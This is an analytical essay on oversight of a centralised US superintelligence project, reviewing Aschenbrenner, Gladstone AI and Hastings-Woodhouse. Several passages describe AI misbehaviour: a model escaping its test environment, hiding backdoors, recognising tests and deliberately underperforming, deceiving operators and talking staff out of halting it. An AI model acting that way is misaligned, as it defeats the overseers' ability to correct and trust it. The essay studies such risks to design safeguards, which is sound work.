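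This is a good argument against leaving such power with one executive, but a weaker one for giving it to the state. Patel objected that a president could misuse the same system, and a government that had nationalised the technology might never give it back. Aschenbrenner answered that the American military could already kill every civilian in the country, and that laws and institutions restrain it. But those restraints work largely through people, such as officers who refuse illegal orders. In a footnote, he observes that a company chief planning a coup would not need the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with an automated army would not need soldiers' help either. Aschenbrenner proposes making the AI systems follow the constitution, so this check would depend on somebody verifying that they do.

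Aschenbrenner's case for safety also depends on how far the United States is ahead of China. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a two-year lead would let the Americans pause for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power from making models more capable to making them controllable. A two-month lead would leave no margin. Competing companies would find it hard to agree on a pause, and if China had stolen their model weights, they would have no lead. He rejects a safety treaty as a substitute because either side could break out of it quickly and gain a decisive advantage.

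For this to work, the project must keep its secrets, hold a lead of years and have leaders who are willing to give up part of that lead. It is far from obvious that they would be, since people who had built the project to win a race would have to slow down on ambiguous evidence, probably amid reports of Chinese progress. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was far from building a bomb, but work at Los Alamos continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Merging the companies would still have the real advantage of ending the race between them.

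Aschenbrenner told Patel that Congress would have to approve the money and should ideally confirm the project's head, that the courts and the First Amendment would still apply, and that allies would have a say. Each of these checks has a gap. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was, which Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat. Confirming the project's head would give senators no say in that person's later decision to train a model. A court needs someone to bring a case, and a staff member who revealed classified evidence to start one could go to prison. Aschenbrenner's model for the alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb on others without each other's consent, but Congress ended most of that cooperation in 1946.

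These checks are also slow. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could cope with an intelligence explosion, because the situation would change every week and nobody could spend years on careful evaluations and standards. Congress and the courts are rarely faster than a regulator, so the same doubt applies to them. When Patel said that American institutions had almost broken several times, Aschenbrenner replied that they had held. A commenter on *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a discussion of the interview, doubted that they would also hold once superintelligence exists. The commenter argued that a government consists of individuals with their own incentives, and that superintelligence could let one of them impose a whole vision of society, which nobody can do with nuclear weapons.

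### Who would decide that a system is safe

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The *Situational Awareness* chapter on it, *IIIc. Superalignment*, explains why safety would be hard to judge. Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the answers. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, the raters could not tell whether the code contained a backdoor. Aschenbrenner would therefore use AI systems to help people check other AI systems, plant faults in models to see whether safety training removes them, and look for signs of lying in a model's internal computations. He admits that the science of measuring alignment is in its infancy.

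He is much less specific about who would weigh the results. He says leaders should eventually treat approval of each new generation of superintelligence "as seriously as the decision to launch a military operation", which suggests that a commander would decide after taking advice. In *The Project* he imagines decision-makers who have ambiguous alignment measurements and new intelligence that China has stolen the weights, and who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He wants a serious chain of command to make that decision. He dismisses the companies' safety committees as "pretty meaningless" because no company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety, but he doesn't propose a stronger committee to replace them.

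No outside evaluator takes part in these decisions. The NSA's testers would come from outside the project, but their job would be to look for ways to break in, and a model that is secure against theft could still deceive its operators. Allied governments would coordinate with the Americans on safety, but Aschenbrenner does not say whether their scientists could examine a model or object to a training run. He doesn't rule out a role for outsiders, and he acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out how the project's checks and balances should work.

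Even an evaluator with full access would get much of the evidence from the project's own AI systems. In one of Aschenbrenner's scenarios, automated researchers report that the alignment measurements look good, but the staff neither understand the work nor fully trust the report. To do better, outside reviewers would probably need their own AI tools and the computing power to run them.

### Does the forecast encourage a race?

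Critics object that such a forecast can help bring about what it describes. If influential people persuade officials that national survival depends on superintelligence, those officials may start a race to build it, making a pause or a joint international project much harder to propose. The critics cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis found that great powers tended to deal badly with earlier threats to all of humanity when they saw them mainly as matters of national security. But governments may instead think in national terms because cooperation has already failed. Aschenbrenner answers that Washington and Beijing will notice the military value of AI whatever anyone writes. That is plausible, but he also urges the government to act early, so he is trying to influence events as well as predict them.

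In *AI Timelines and National Security*, the legal writer Trent Kannegieter (2024) argued that leaders who believe a decisive contest will end within three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising the laboratories and excluding foreign researchers. He compared this thinking to the domino theory, which held that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours and which helped take the United States into Vietnam. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis, which is a reason to check the claims carefully but does not refute them.

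Kannegieter's technical case against AGI by 2027 is much weaker now than when he made it. He relied partly on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, on which the best model then scored 43%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that Anthropic model. His warning about haste still holds, because it matters even more if AGI is close.

Other critics doubt that a takeover is necessary. Electricity, jet engines and computers became essential to armed forces while private companies went on making them. The government buys the general technology and keeps only the weapons it builds from it secret. This approach suits AI if a model is a general input like electricity, but works less well if most of the military value is in a single file that a spy can copy.

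Patel suggested a compromise in which several companies keep competing, the government helps with their security, and each company talks to the president's national security adviser before launching its next training cluster. That would give someone outside the company a say before training begins. Aschenbrenner replied that no government would let a private company attack Chinese data centres, so the state would have to be closely involved anyway, and that they were really debating what form its involvement should take. This makes his forecast easier to defend but much vaguer. Intelligence agencies guarding several private companies might fit it, and so would a single merged laboratory in the desert, where an outside evaluator would be far less likely to get in.

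By the end of 2026, only the looser version of Aschenbrenner's forecast had begun to come true, though the period it covers was just beginning and runs until 2028. The NSA was helping to assess the cyber capabilities of new models, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer, much the kind of warning he had expected. But the assessments were voluntary, rival companies still trained the leading models, and the government's AI programmes of 2025 and 2026 had not merged those companies.

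## Gladstone AI's plan for a secured superintelligence project

Aschenbrenner left the design of a government project mostly open. In April 2025 the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded Gladstone AI, tried to work out the practical details in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They asked how the United States could protect a superintelligence from thieves and saboteurs, control it, and stop the few people in charge from abusing it. Their chapter on the last problem, "The chain of command", covers oversight in more depth than Aschenbrenner or the US-China Commission did.

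The Harrises take no side on whether there should be a project, as Perrigo noted in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article for TIME. But they urge haste, writing that the race to superintelligence "is already on" and that builders might have to start on a fully secure data centre within months.

### How the brothers made the report

The Harrises spent 12 months on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel to assess its security. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices about what politicians might accept.

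The Harris brothers say an unredacted version circulated in the White House in the weeks before publication. The public version has 62 pages, with many passages blacked out. The brothers randomised the length of the gaps, presumably so that nobody could guess the missing words. Prince William County in Virginia hosts a copy on its website.

Readers can check some of the remaining claims. The Harrises estimate that the Arizona factory of the chipmaker TSMC could produce the equivalent of about 11.5 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, in a year if it made nothing else. They calculate this in a footnote from 20,000 silicon wafers a month, 80% of them usable, with about 60 chips on each. Their main example of a model escaping its limits, an OpenAI system that broke out of its test environment to finish a hacking exercise, comes from a document OpenAI published.

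The interviews are much harder to check. The Harrises name almost none of the people they quote and don't explain how they chose them. They call the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside. They cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, but those only show that Chinese espionage against the industry is real. The claim about all the leading laboratories rests on the word of a former defence official and other anonymous sources.

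A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers that the company had left serious security weaknesses unfixed for months. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated and that a board committee oversaw a rigorous security programme. The public version leaves out technical details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Public sources also don't establish whether the threat has already caused harm. The OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the findings as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. But the Harrises told Perrigo about an attack on a large American company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property.

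The Harrises also report that AI safety researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10% and 80%, based on conversations with 12 current or former researchers at leading companies. The brothers saw no difference between those with and without a financial stake in the companies, but a sample of 12 was unlikely to reveal one. An earlier report they wrote for the US government also relied on a small sample. According to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), they asked a handful of technical sources for the odds that AI would have "global and irreversible effects", and got answers from 4% to 20%. Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report*, praised that report's plan as concrete and detailed, but thought its evidence would not persuade an informed sceptic.

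Sources other than the anonymous interviews also support the general warning about security. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that Chinese intelligence badly outmatched American AI companies. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the data centres under construction are not on track to withstand the most capable states.

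### The security demands

The Harrises want the project to meet the highest level of a five-level security scale that RAND published in 2024, which is designed to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. One expert told them that even the level below would take at least 18 months to two years to reach. Several teams studying whether existing data centres could meet the highest level had provisionally concluded that they could not. So the brothers recommend building new ones in remote parts of the country, with intelligence agencies helping to design them from the start.

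The Harrises also want American or allied factories to make the critical components, many of which come from China. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed protection was to control everything from the mine to the finished machine. They accept that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make attacks hard enough that the United States could identify the attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate.

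As in Aschenbrenner's plan, staff would go through intense vetting and continuous monitoring. They might also have to hand over their personal phones and laptops for inspection. The brothers admit that such measures slow research and frustrate researchers, but expect many of the best to join anyway out of a sense of calling.

The Harrises' most unusual demand is that the project work with an offensive counterintelligence team from its first day. The team would look for spies and act against them, and the wider effort would try to disrupt Chinese AI projects. The Harrises concede that this could lead to escalation, but think a private company close to superintelligence would also provoke attacks.

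The project's ties to secret operations would probably make safety review much harder. In a footnote, the Harrises suggest that the project might loosen the controls on an AI system so that it could support offensive hacking. An evaluator who asked why the controls had changed would then be asking about a secret operation, and might not get an answer even with clearance to examine the model.

### What the rules would mean for outside reviewers

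The Harrises would allow foreign researchers to work on the project. One senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at the leading companies came from abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. The Harrises warn that Beijing pressures people, including some US citizens of Chinese origin, through their relatives and property in China, so they want detailed checks on family ties and travel. They also suggest greatly expanding the Limited Access Authorization, a permit that lets a foreign specialist see some classified information. It normally covers information only up to the Secret level, so the most sensitive work would probably need a new rule.

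These rules are for the project's staff, and the Harrises don't explain how they would apply to an outside evaluator. The rules would probably apply in full, because anyone who can test a model thoroughly will learn things that a spy would want to know. Britain's AI Security Institute would need special permission for its staff. American academics with family in China might fail the vetting even if they were competent and honest.

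The Harrises think the government's ordinary clearance process is too slow and misses useful information, so they want private firms to run faster and better checks that the government would recognise. If evaluators could use the same process, a university team might gain access within weeks, although somebody in the project would still have to agree that it had a need to know.

The Harrises want an executive order that would let companies hire and fire people based on these checks, so that they can avoid wrongful termination lawsuits. A manager could use that power to fire a researcher for reporting an inconvenient test result, and the researcher might be unable to prove the real reason in court. The Harrises also call for strong whistleblower protection, but they don't say which rule would take precedence if the two conflicted.

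Gladstone AI says one advantage of remote sites is that "leaky municipal record-keeping" and requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, would be less likely to expose sensitive details. It doesn't propose abolishing the right to ask, but it mentions that right only as a possible leak and not as a way for the public to watch the government.

The plan would also exempt secure AI data centres from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study and disclose the environmental effects of major projects, and put time limits on lawsuits. Environmental disclosures and lawsuits wouldn't show whether a model is safe. But people have to know about a project before they can ask about its safety, and these disclosures and lawsuits help journalists and residents find out that a project exists, how big it is and who runs it.

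### The chain of command

The Harrises fear that a superintelligence under human control could let one person at a computer launch crippling cyberattacks or persuasion campaigns without anyone else's approval or knowledge. A political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They want checks in place before the project builds such a system, because whoever controlled it could use it to deceive or persuade anyone who tried to restrain them.

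They acknowledge that oversight takes time to develop and slows the work, and that informing more people about major decisions makes leaks more likely. The brothers call time and security "hard requirements" and say the project has to trade off its protection from corruption against them. Taken literally, that means oversight gives way when it conflicts with either one. This is a weak position for oversight, because by the brothers' own account the whole project would fail if oversight failed.

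The Harrises' model for balancing these demands is the nuclear chain of command. Specialists in nuclear deterrence told them that authority doesn't always begin with the president and that base commanders can sometimes launch weapons to save time. The Harrises suggest that cyber operators could similarly make certain narrow decisions at once but would have to refer the rest to someone with more democratic accountability.

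Gladstone AI's source for the claim about base commanders is doubtful. It is *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, which mainly covers the late 1950s and early 1960s. The book supports the claim as a description of past practice, but official policy today is that only the president can authorise a nuclear strike.

The Harrises also acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because the crew of a missile silo can do little beyond choosing a target and launching, whereas someone with access to an AI system can ask it for almost anything. They suggest codes or keys to validate instructions, and a ban on working alone with any model that is too persuasive, but leave the design open. These measures would control who may use the system, but would not reveal whether it was deceiving its users.

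The Harrises say the project must be able to halt development on any of three grounds:

- security data that suggest a serious breach;
- technical data which indicate that controlling a superintelligence would be too difficult under current conditions;
- signs that the oversight arrangements are at serious risk of failing.

The third is unusual and sensible, since most plans assume that oversight will keep working. But the overseers are the people most likely to notice that it has failed, and by then they may have been replaced or misled. An outside body with access to the evidence would be a useful backup, but the Harrises don't provide for one. They also don't set thresholds for a halt, say who could order it, or explain how work would resume. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* has more detailed rules for pauses.

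In the chapter on controlling AI, the Harrises want several leaders, responsible for strategy, security and control, to approve the most dangerous training runs. A former intelligence executive suggested adding a technical expert as "a kind of ombudsman of AI control", who would report directly to the project's leaders and have "some amount of authority" over development. Perrigo describes this as letting the people responsible for containment block more powerful systems, but the chapter doesn't say whether one refusal would be enough or whether the leaders could overrule the ombudsman.

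A halt would also have to hold despite the race with China. The Harrises think falling behind because of excessive security is as bad as losing secrets to spies. They propose delaying China's work to lengthen the American lead, and building narrow tools rather than a general superintelligence until researchers know how to control one. Better intelligence on China might even let the United States choose not to build superintelligence. This is more cautious than simply racing, but the time for safety work would depend partly on the success of secret operations that few people could examine.

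### Direct contact with researchers

The most practical proposal is that the oversight team talk to the technical researchers "directly and constantly". Gladstone AI says that some companies use their policy staff as a "smokescreen" and give officials selected information. It heard this complaint from dozens of people in government and the companies. Some researchers wanted to share their concerns with officials, but their employers wouldn't let them.

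Direct contact would let the researcher who ran a test explain how serious an ambiguous warning might be, when a summary for senior managers could easily leave the warning out. The Harrises add a duty to report, which would make silence a breach of the rules. That should make it easier for someone afraid of looking disloyal to speak up, though the Harrises don't define what staff would have to report or how soon.

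It is less clear who would receive the reports. The Harrises ask in one place for protection for researchers who tell the project's leaders that they disagree with company executives, and in another for national security officials to be able to hear from whistleblowers directly. Both routes bypass a company's management but keep the information within the government and the project. A researcher with a complaint about the project's leaders would need another route, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, and the Harrises mention neither.

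### Who would supervise and who would build

If one department oversees the project, the Harrises think it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, with help from the intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command. The department has experience with supercomputers, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but little with the machines used to train modern AI. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the work day to day. So AI companies would develop the AI in a public-private partnership, while officials supervised at a high level and closely monitored security, control and the chain of command.

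This at least separates the people who build the system from those who watch over it. But the department would also be responsible for the project's success, which gives it a reason to play down bad news. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split those functions in 1974. The Harrises suggest that the department could fund a consortium of federally funded research centres to oversee the work, though the department already pays for many of them.

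The Harrises mention outside evaluators in one sentence, writing that the project will need organisations with expertise in "AI auditing, evaluations and control", and research institutions such as universities. That is more than Aschenbrenner offered, and it means that the brothers don't regard outside experts as merely a security risk. But they don't say whether an auditor could see the model weights, publish a finding or object to a training run. The project could meet the stated need by hiring evaluators as contractors, whom it could dismiss at any time, instead of using independent ones.

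The funding plan also gives private investors a reason to want models judged secure. The Harrises expect the project to cost more than $300 billion a year, too much for the government to pay alone, so investors would share the profits from any model that the project judged secure enough to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, because the market does not reward them enough.

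The Harrises also want money that does not expire at the end of the financial year, to protect the project from budget disputes. They concede in a footnote that Congress would give up some of its power over the budget, much as it would under the Commission's multiyear contracts. This is hard to reconcile with the democratic accountability they want.

### Public oversight of secret decisions

The Harrises argue that an American project would have "public oversight", unlike a Chinese one, and urge the government to commit to "as much transparency and oversight as we can". But they also say that information about major decisions will have to be "closely held", and that the controlling group must stay small for security.

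The two demands are partly compatible. The government could publish the rules for approving a training run, the grounds for a halt and the names of those who can dismiss an overseer, while keeping the intelligence and the technical evidence secret. Cleared members of Congress and independent evaluators could then check whether the project had followed its rules. The Harrises list many of the questions these rules would have to settle, including how many people should approve a major decision and who should test the chain of command for foreign influence, but they leave the answers to whoever designs the project.

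Without those answers, "democratic accountability" could mean very little. The brothers say the project should answer to elected representatives, as the armed forces do under civilian leadership. Civilian control places generals under the president and the defence secretary, but it doesn't let voters see particular decisions. A project run entirely within the executive branch could meet that standard even if Congress knew almost nothing about it.

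Gladstone AI's strategic argument for oversight supports more disclosure. Gladstone thinks public commitments would help the United States win allies in a race, because China could not credibly make the same promise. But allies would have little reason to believe a promise if they couldn't verify that it was being kept. To win them over, the project would have to show outsiders at least some evidence that its checks worked.

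Redactions in the public version of *America's Superintelligence Project* limit outside scrutiny of the plan itself. The Harrises write that a key objective must be to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the strategic environment, but they redact their explanation of what these are. They also redact what they consider one of the best things to have in a close race if the available control techniques might fail. There may be good reasons for both redactions, but readers cannot judge the project's purpose or its plan for one of the most dangerous situations it could face.

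### Criticism and the authors' replies

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said he took their report as a warning against a national project. For him, the long list of vulnerabilities, the compromises with American values and the concentration of power were reason enough to look for an alternative. He would rather try to rebuild trust with China, even if the chance of success was small, than rely on controlling a superintelligence built in a hurry.

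Edouard Harris conceded part of this. He said it wasn't clear that a superintelligence would give its owner much of an advantage with present methods of control, because it would pursue its own goals. Jeremie Harris replied that people who take that danger seriously tend to ignore a second one. Officials who had dealt with China had told the brothers that no agreement was possible under current circumstances, and the hardware to verify one did not exist. Jeremie called the problem overconstrained, meaning that no available plan satisfies all its conditions.

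Labenz and the Harrises therefore agree about much of the danger and differ mainly on which long shot to pursue. The brothers' evidence against cooperation is biased because they relied heavily on security professionals, whose job is to expect the worst of China. They later interviewed arms control negotiators as well, but afterward told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that they still didn't expect a treaty, partly because the Senate would have to ratify it.

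Jeremie Harris also recalled that in 2020, staff at Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work, told him and his brother not to brief the government, warning that officials would ignore the risks and start a Manhattan Project. The brothers briefed officials anyway, and said those they met reacted reasonably. No such project has followed so far, but an amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June called for an assessment of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, including its chain of command and counterintelligence.

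The brothers now expect an AI accident that kills many people to create the decisive pressure for a slowdown, after which the American and Chinese leaders would deal with each other directly. Their 2025 report had already called for tamper-proof monitoring built into AI chips, so that each country could check the other's compliance without trusting it. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that the technology to do this with confidence did not yet exist.

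## Hastings-Woodhouse's design for safety bodies inside a government project

The Harris brothers wanted their project to be able to stop, but they did not say who could order a halt or how work would start again. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse tried to answer both questions in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, written in 2025 on a fellowship from Pivotal, a programme for people starting out in AI safety research. She assumes that the government has centralised AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should, and asks what would make the project less dangerous. She thinks it matters that authoritarian states don't get AGI first, but she also wants the project to be able to give up the race if it can't control what it is building.

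Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven "safety features". Four directly concern review: rules for passing warnings upwards, rules for pausing work, an oversight board, and two teams that audit the project and estimate its risks. The others are an intelligence office that tracks China's progress and makes plans for crises, a separate project on ways to verify an international agreement, and a plan that limits how much research AI systems may take over.

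Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the researcher prepares topics but lets the conversation follow whatever the expert thinks is important. Such interviews are good for collecting ideas and hearing about problems that nobody has written down. They can't show that a mechanism would work, or even how many experts support it, and Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how many people she spoke to or which recommendations came from them. Most of her evidence consists of comparisons with nuclear regulators, airlines, carmakers and intelligence agencies. Readers can at least check these comparisons, unlike the Harrises' anonymous sources.

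### How a warning would reach the leaders

Hastings-Woodhouse wants reporting to begin during training, because a model could escape control or fall into a thief's hands before anyone releases it. Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders, the audit team and the risk-monitoring team on three occasions:

- at regular dates, for example every quarter;
- whenever "effective compute" has grown by a set factor (this measure counts better algorithms as well as more computing power);
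- whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list.

Each trigger covers a gap in the others. A list of abilities can only include those somebody has thought of, while the compute trigger catches a much larger model whose abilities nobody has looked for yet. Regular reports would pick up changes that need little computing, such as giving an old model new tools.

A smaller factor makes the compute trigger apply more often. In the company safety policies that Hastings-Woodhouse compared, OpenAI's factor was two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If a new model had ten times the effective compute of the last one, OpenAI's rule would require three reports along the way and each of the others one. She doesn't choose a number, but she wants cautious thresholds while the science of testing is immature. She also wants staff to report a dangerous ability well before it is serious enough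 to force a pause.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to rush warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to the most detailed public description, from 1979, any official could write a CRITIC message, and the NSA then sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of other traffic. An AGI project would have to let contractors write messages too. Only the NSA could transmit them, however, so a copy of the system would let one agency hold back a warning.

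CRITIC would suit an engineer who sees a model breaking out of its test environment, but not one who thinks the tests are badly designed. For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Differing Professional Opinions process of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. Three people review an employee's objection, ideally people who know the subject and are outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal. The process is supposed to settle the objection, whereas many agencies' dissent channels only ensure that leaders receive it.

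Members of the audit team might sit on the AGI project's panels. They would understand the technology, but a small, closed project has few people independent of a dispute. Anonymity would also be hard to protect if, as Aschenbrenner proposes, only dozens of people knew the details of any one method.

A dissent process also leaves records that overseers can request. In September 2026, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked for every differing opinion its staff had filed about a sweeping revision of its safety rules, along with the managers' replies. Their letter set a 15-day deadline (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Members of Congress with access to an AGI project could request the same kinds of records.

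But an agency can sometimes abolish a process it created for itself. The Department of Energy, whose dissent channel is another of Hastings-Woodhouse's examples, revised 46 internal directives and cancelled four in August 2026. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in November contains the complaint that the changes "eliminate formal dispute-resolution mechanisms". The letter does not identify them, so the department's differing-opinions process may have survived. Congress could avoid the problem by putting the process in the law that sets up the AGI project.

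Hastings-Woodhouse would also extend federal whistleblower protection to people who use these channels, including those who can't prove a specific danger but reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

### Stopping a training run

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's preferred rule, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by contacting one designated person, a role senior staff would fill in turn. The person on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to talk people out of stopping it. Staff might then have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior executive-branch official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume.

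The president could also order an immediate halt, perhaps during a confrontation with a country that feared American AGI. An air-gapped data centre can't have a remote switch, so the order would go through the same person on duty.

Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and to training that teaches junior airline crew to challenge a captain. These are good precedents for encouraging people to speak up, but weaker ones for resolving the concerns they raise. A defective car part is usually easy to recognise once the line has stopped, while researchers might argue for weeks about what a model's odd behaviour meant.

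The project would also have to stop at "intolerable risk thresholds" set in advance. To detect when a model reaches them, Hastings-Woodhouse wants demanding tests of whether it could cause large-scale damage, for instance by guiding an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. She rightly thinks a single project has an advantage over competing companies, since it can apply one set of thresholds without a domestic rival overtaking it. But the race with China would remain, and she expects it to tempt leaders into accepting more risk when the tests are inconclusive.

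Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency procedure applies to training runs. She is less specific about a model already in use inside the project, but she wants its safety case to include a plan for sudden dangers. That plan would need to specify who may shut the model down and how quickly.

### One model from plan to wider permissions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often set out the argument as a diagram, assess how confident they are in it, and revise it throughout the system's life. Hastings-Woodhouse likes the method because it puts the burden of proof on the builders, who must show that the next step is safe before the project takes it.

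Suppose the project plans a model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor. The first checkpoint comes before pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The technical team presents a safety case for the training run, and the risk-monitoring team separately estimates the chance of catastrophe. The audit team checks that the technical team has followed the rules. The board has the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors, so its members don't have to rely on the written safety case alone. The board must approve the run by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the board's size or the proportion of votes required, but on a board of five with a two-thirds rule, two members could block the run.

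Training begins, and staff report each time effective compute passes a threshold. Halfway through, an engineer sees signs that the model is looking for a way out of its test environment. She calls the person on duty, who stops the run. The audit and risk-monitoring teams find the threat credible and pass it on. Before training can resume, the technical team has to present a new safety case to the board and win another supermajority vote.

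The second checkpoint comes after pre-training and before the team starts post-training, which improves the model's skills in particular fields and adds safety features. The staff can now test a finished base model, but the results may still mislead them because some models can recognise a test and deliberately perform badly.

The third vote decides whether anyone in the project may use the model for real work. The board could let safety researchers use it but not staff who want its help designing a more capable successor. A fourth vote is needed whenever staff want to give the model more data, computing power or access to other systems, such as the internet. Researchers might ask for this often, so the fourth vote could take up more of the board's time than the other three combined.

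The president could halt training at any stage. Hastings-Woodhouse's design does not require anyone outside the project and the executive branch to see a safety case, and it sets no separate checkpoint for releasing a model to the public.

### The board, the auditors and the risk estimates

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to have civilian leaders and to give technical experts full votes. She contrasts this with the Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic energy in 1945. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not members and their recommendations were not binding.

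Hastings-Woodhouse's main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency that reviews safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people.

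The AGI board would have much more power than the DNFSB, whose recommendations the Energy Department must answer but can reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AGI board binding authority over training at a new level of computing and over the research uses of a finished model. Its authority would cover only technical safety, leaving strategy and diplomacy to others. She admits that technical safety isn't clearly separate from strategy, since fear of falling behind could affect how much risk the members accept.

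Choosing the experts would also be difficult. Nuclear safety is an established profession, but researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic risks from AI. Hastings-Woodhouse would judge candidates on their knowledge of misuse and loss of control. She suggests looking in the federal testing centre (called CAISI in 2025), defence testing agencies, and non-profit groups such as METR and Redwood Research. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in AI safety, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how people saw the risk. Her test would therefore probably produce a board more worried than the AI profession as a whole. That may be reasonable for a safety board, but a president who wanted speed could easily call it biased.

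Hastings-Woodhouse separates two jobs below the board. One belongs to an audit team, which would check whether the project followed its rules and whether those rules worked, partly by trying to make the project's safety methods fail. One option is a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand records and hear from whistleblowers, but few people know both auditing and AI.

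The risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and forecast it several steps ahead. In a 1983 report, the National Research Council warned that risk estimates suffer when people mix them with decisions about which risks are worth taking. But the Council opposed giving the two tasks to entirely separate staff, for fear that they would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate staff because the pressure to beat China could distort the estimates, and suggests weekly meetings to keep the teams in touch.

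No reliable method exists for making these estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the project's own AI systems might help, with the board's approval, but a deceptive model could then influence the estimate of its own danger.

### Outsiders and publication

The audit and risk-monitoring teams would belong to the project. The board is harder to classify as internal or external, because its members could come from outside and would not answer to the project's managers, but they would act as the project's approval body. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit board members and auditors from METR and similar groups, but her design gives the groups themselves no right to test the models. The Defense Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, might also review the project, though she doubts they have the technical expertise.

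Outsiders would have the best chance of joining the verification project. Its staff could have less strict clearances and work with foreign researchers, because the methods for checking compliance with a treaty are less sensitive than the AI models. The staff would develop tools such as chips that enforce agreed limits, and would have no role in reviewing the AGI.

The public would learn about the project's safety mainly from the twice-yearly report on the Defense Department inspector general's findings, which goes to Congress and becomes public within 60 days, without anything that would threaten national security. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't ask the project to publish its safety cases, votes or risk estimates. If the project paused because of an imminent catastrophe, she would have the United States tell China and ideally show it evidence, so Chinese officials might learn about the danger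 before the American public did.

Congress can't count on receiving a classified audit either. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* describes a dispute from early 2026 over undercover tests of airport checkpoints. Senator Chuck Grassley confronted the homeland security secretary with allegations that her department had barred its inspector general from discussing the findings with certain congressional committees, and said the GAO had been unable to get the report. A special inspector general for AGI would need a clear legal right to brief named committees.

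### Could the board resist a president who wanted speed?

A president could leave the board's seats empty, withhold information from it or dismiss its members. The first two have happened to the DNFSB since Hastings-Woodhouse chose it as a model. Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reports that by July 2026 only one of the DNFSB's five seats was filled. The Spokesman-Review cites a GAO warning that after a year with fewer than three members, the DNFSB could in effect give only nonbinding advice.

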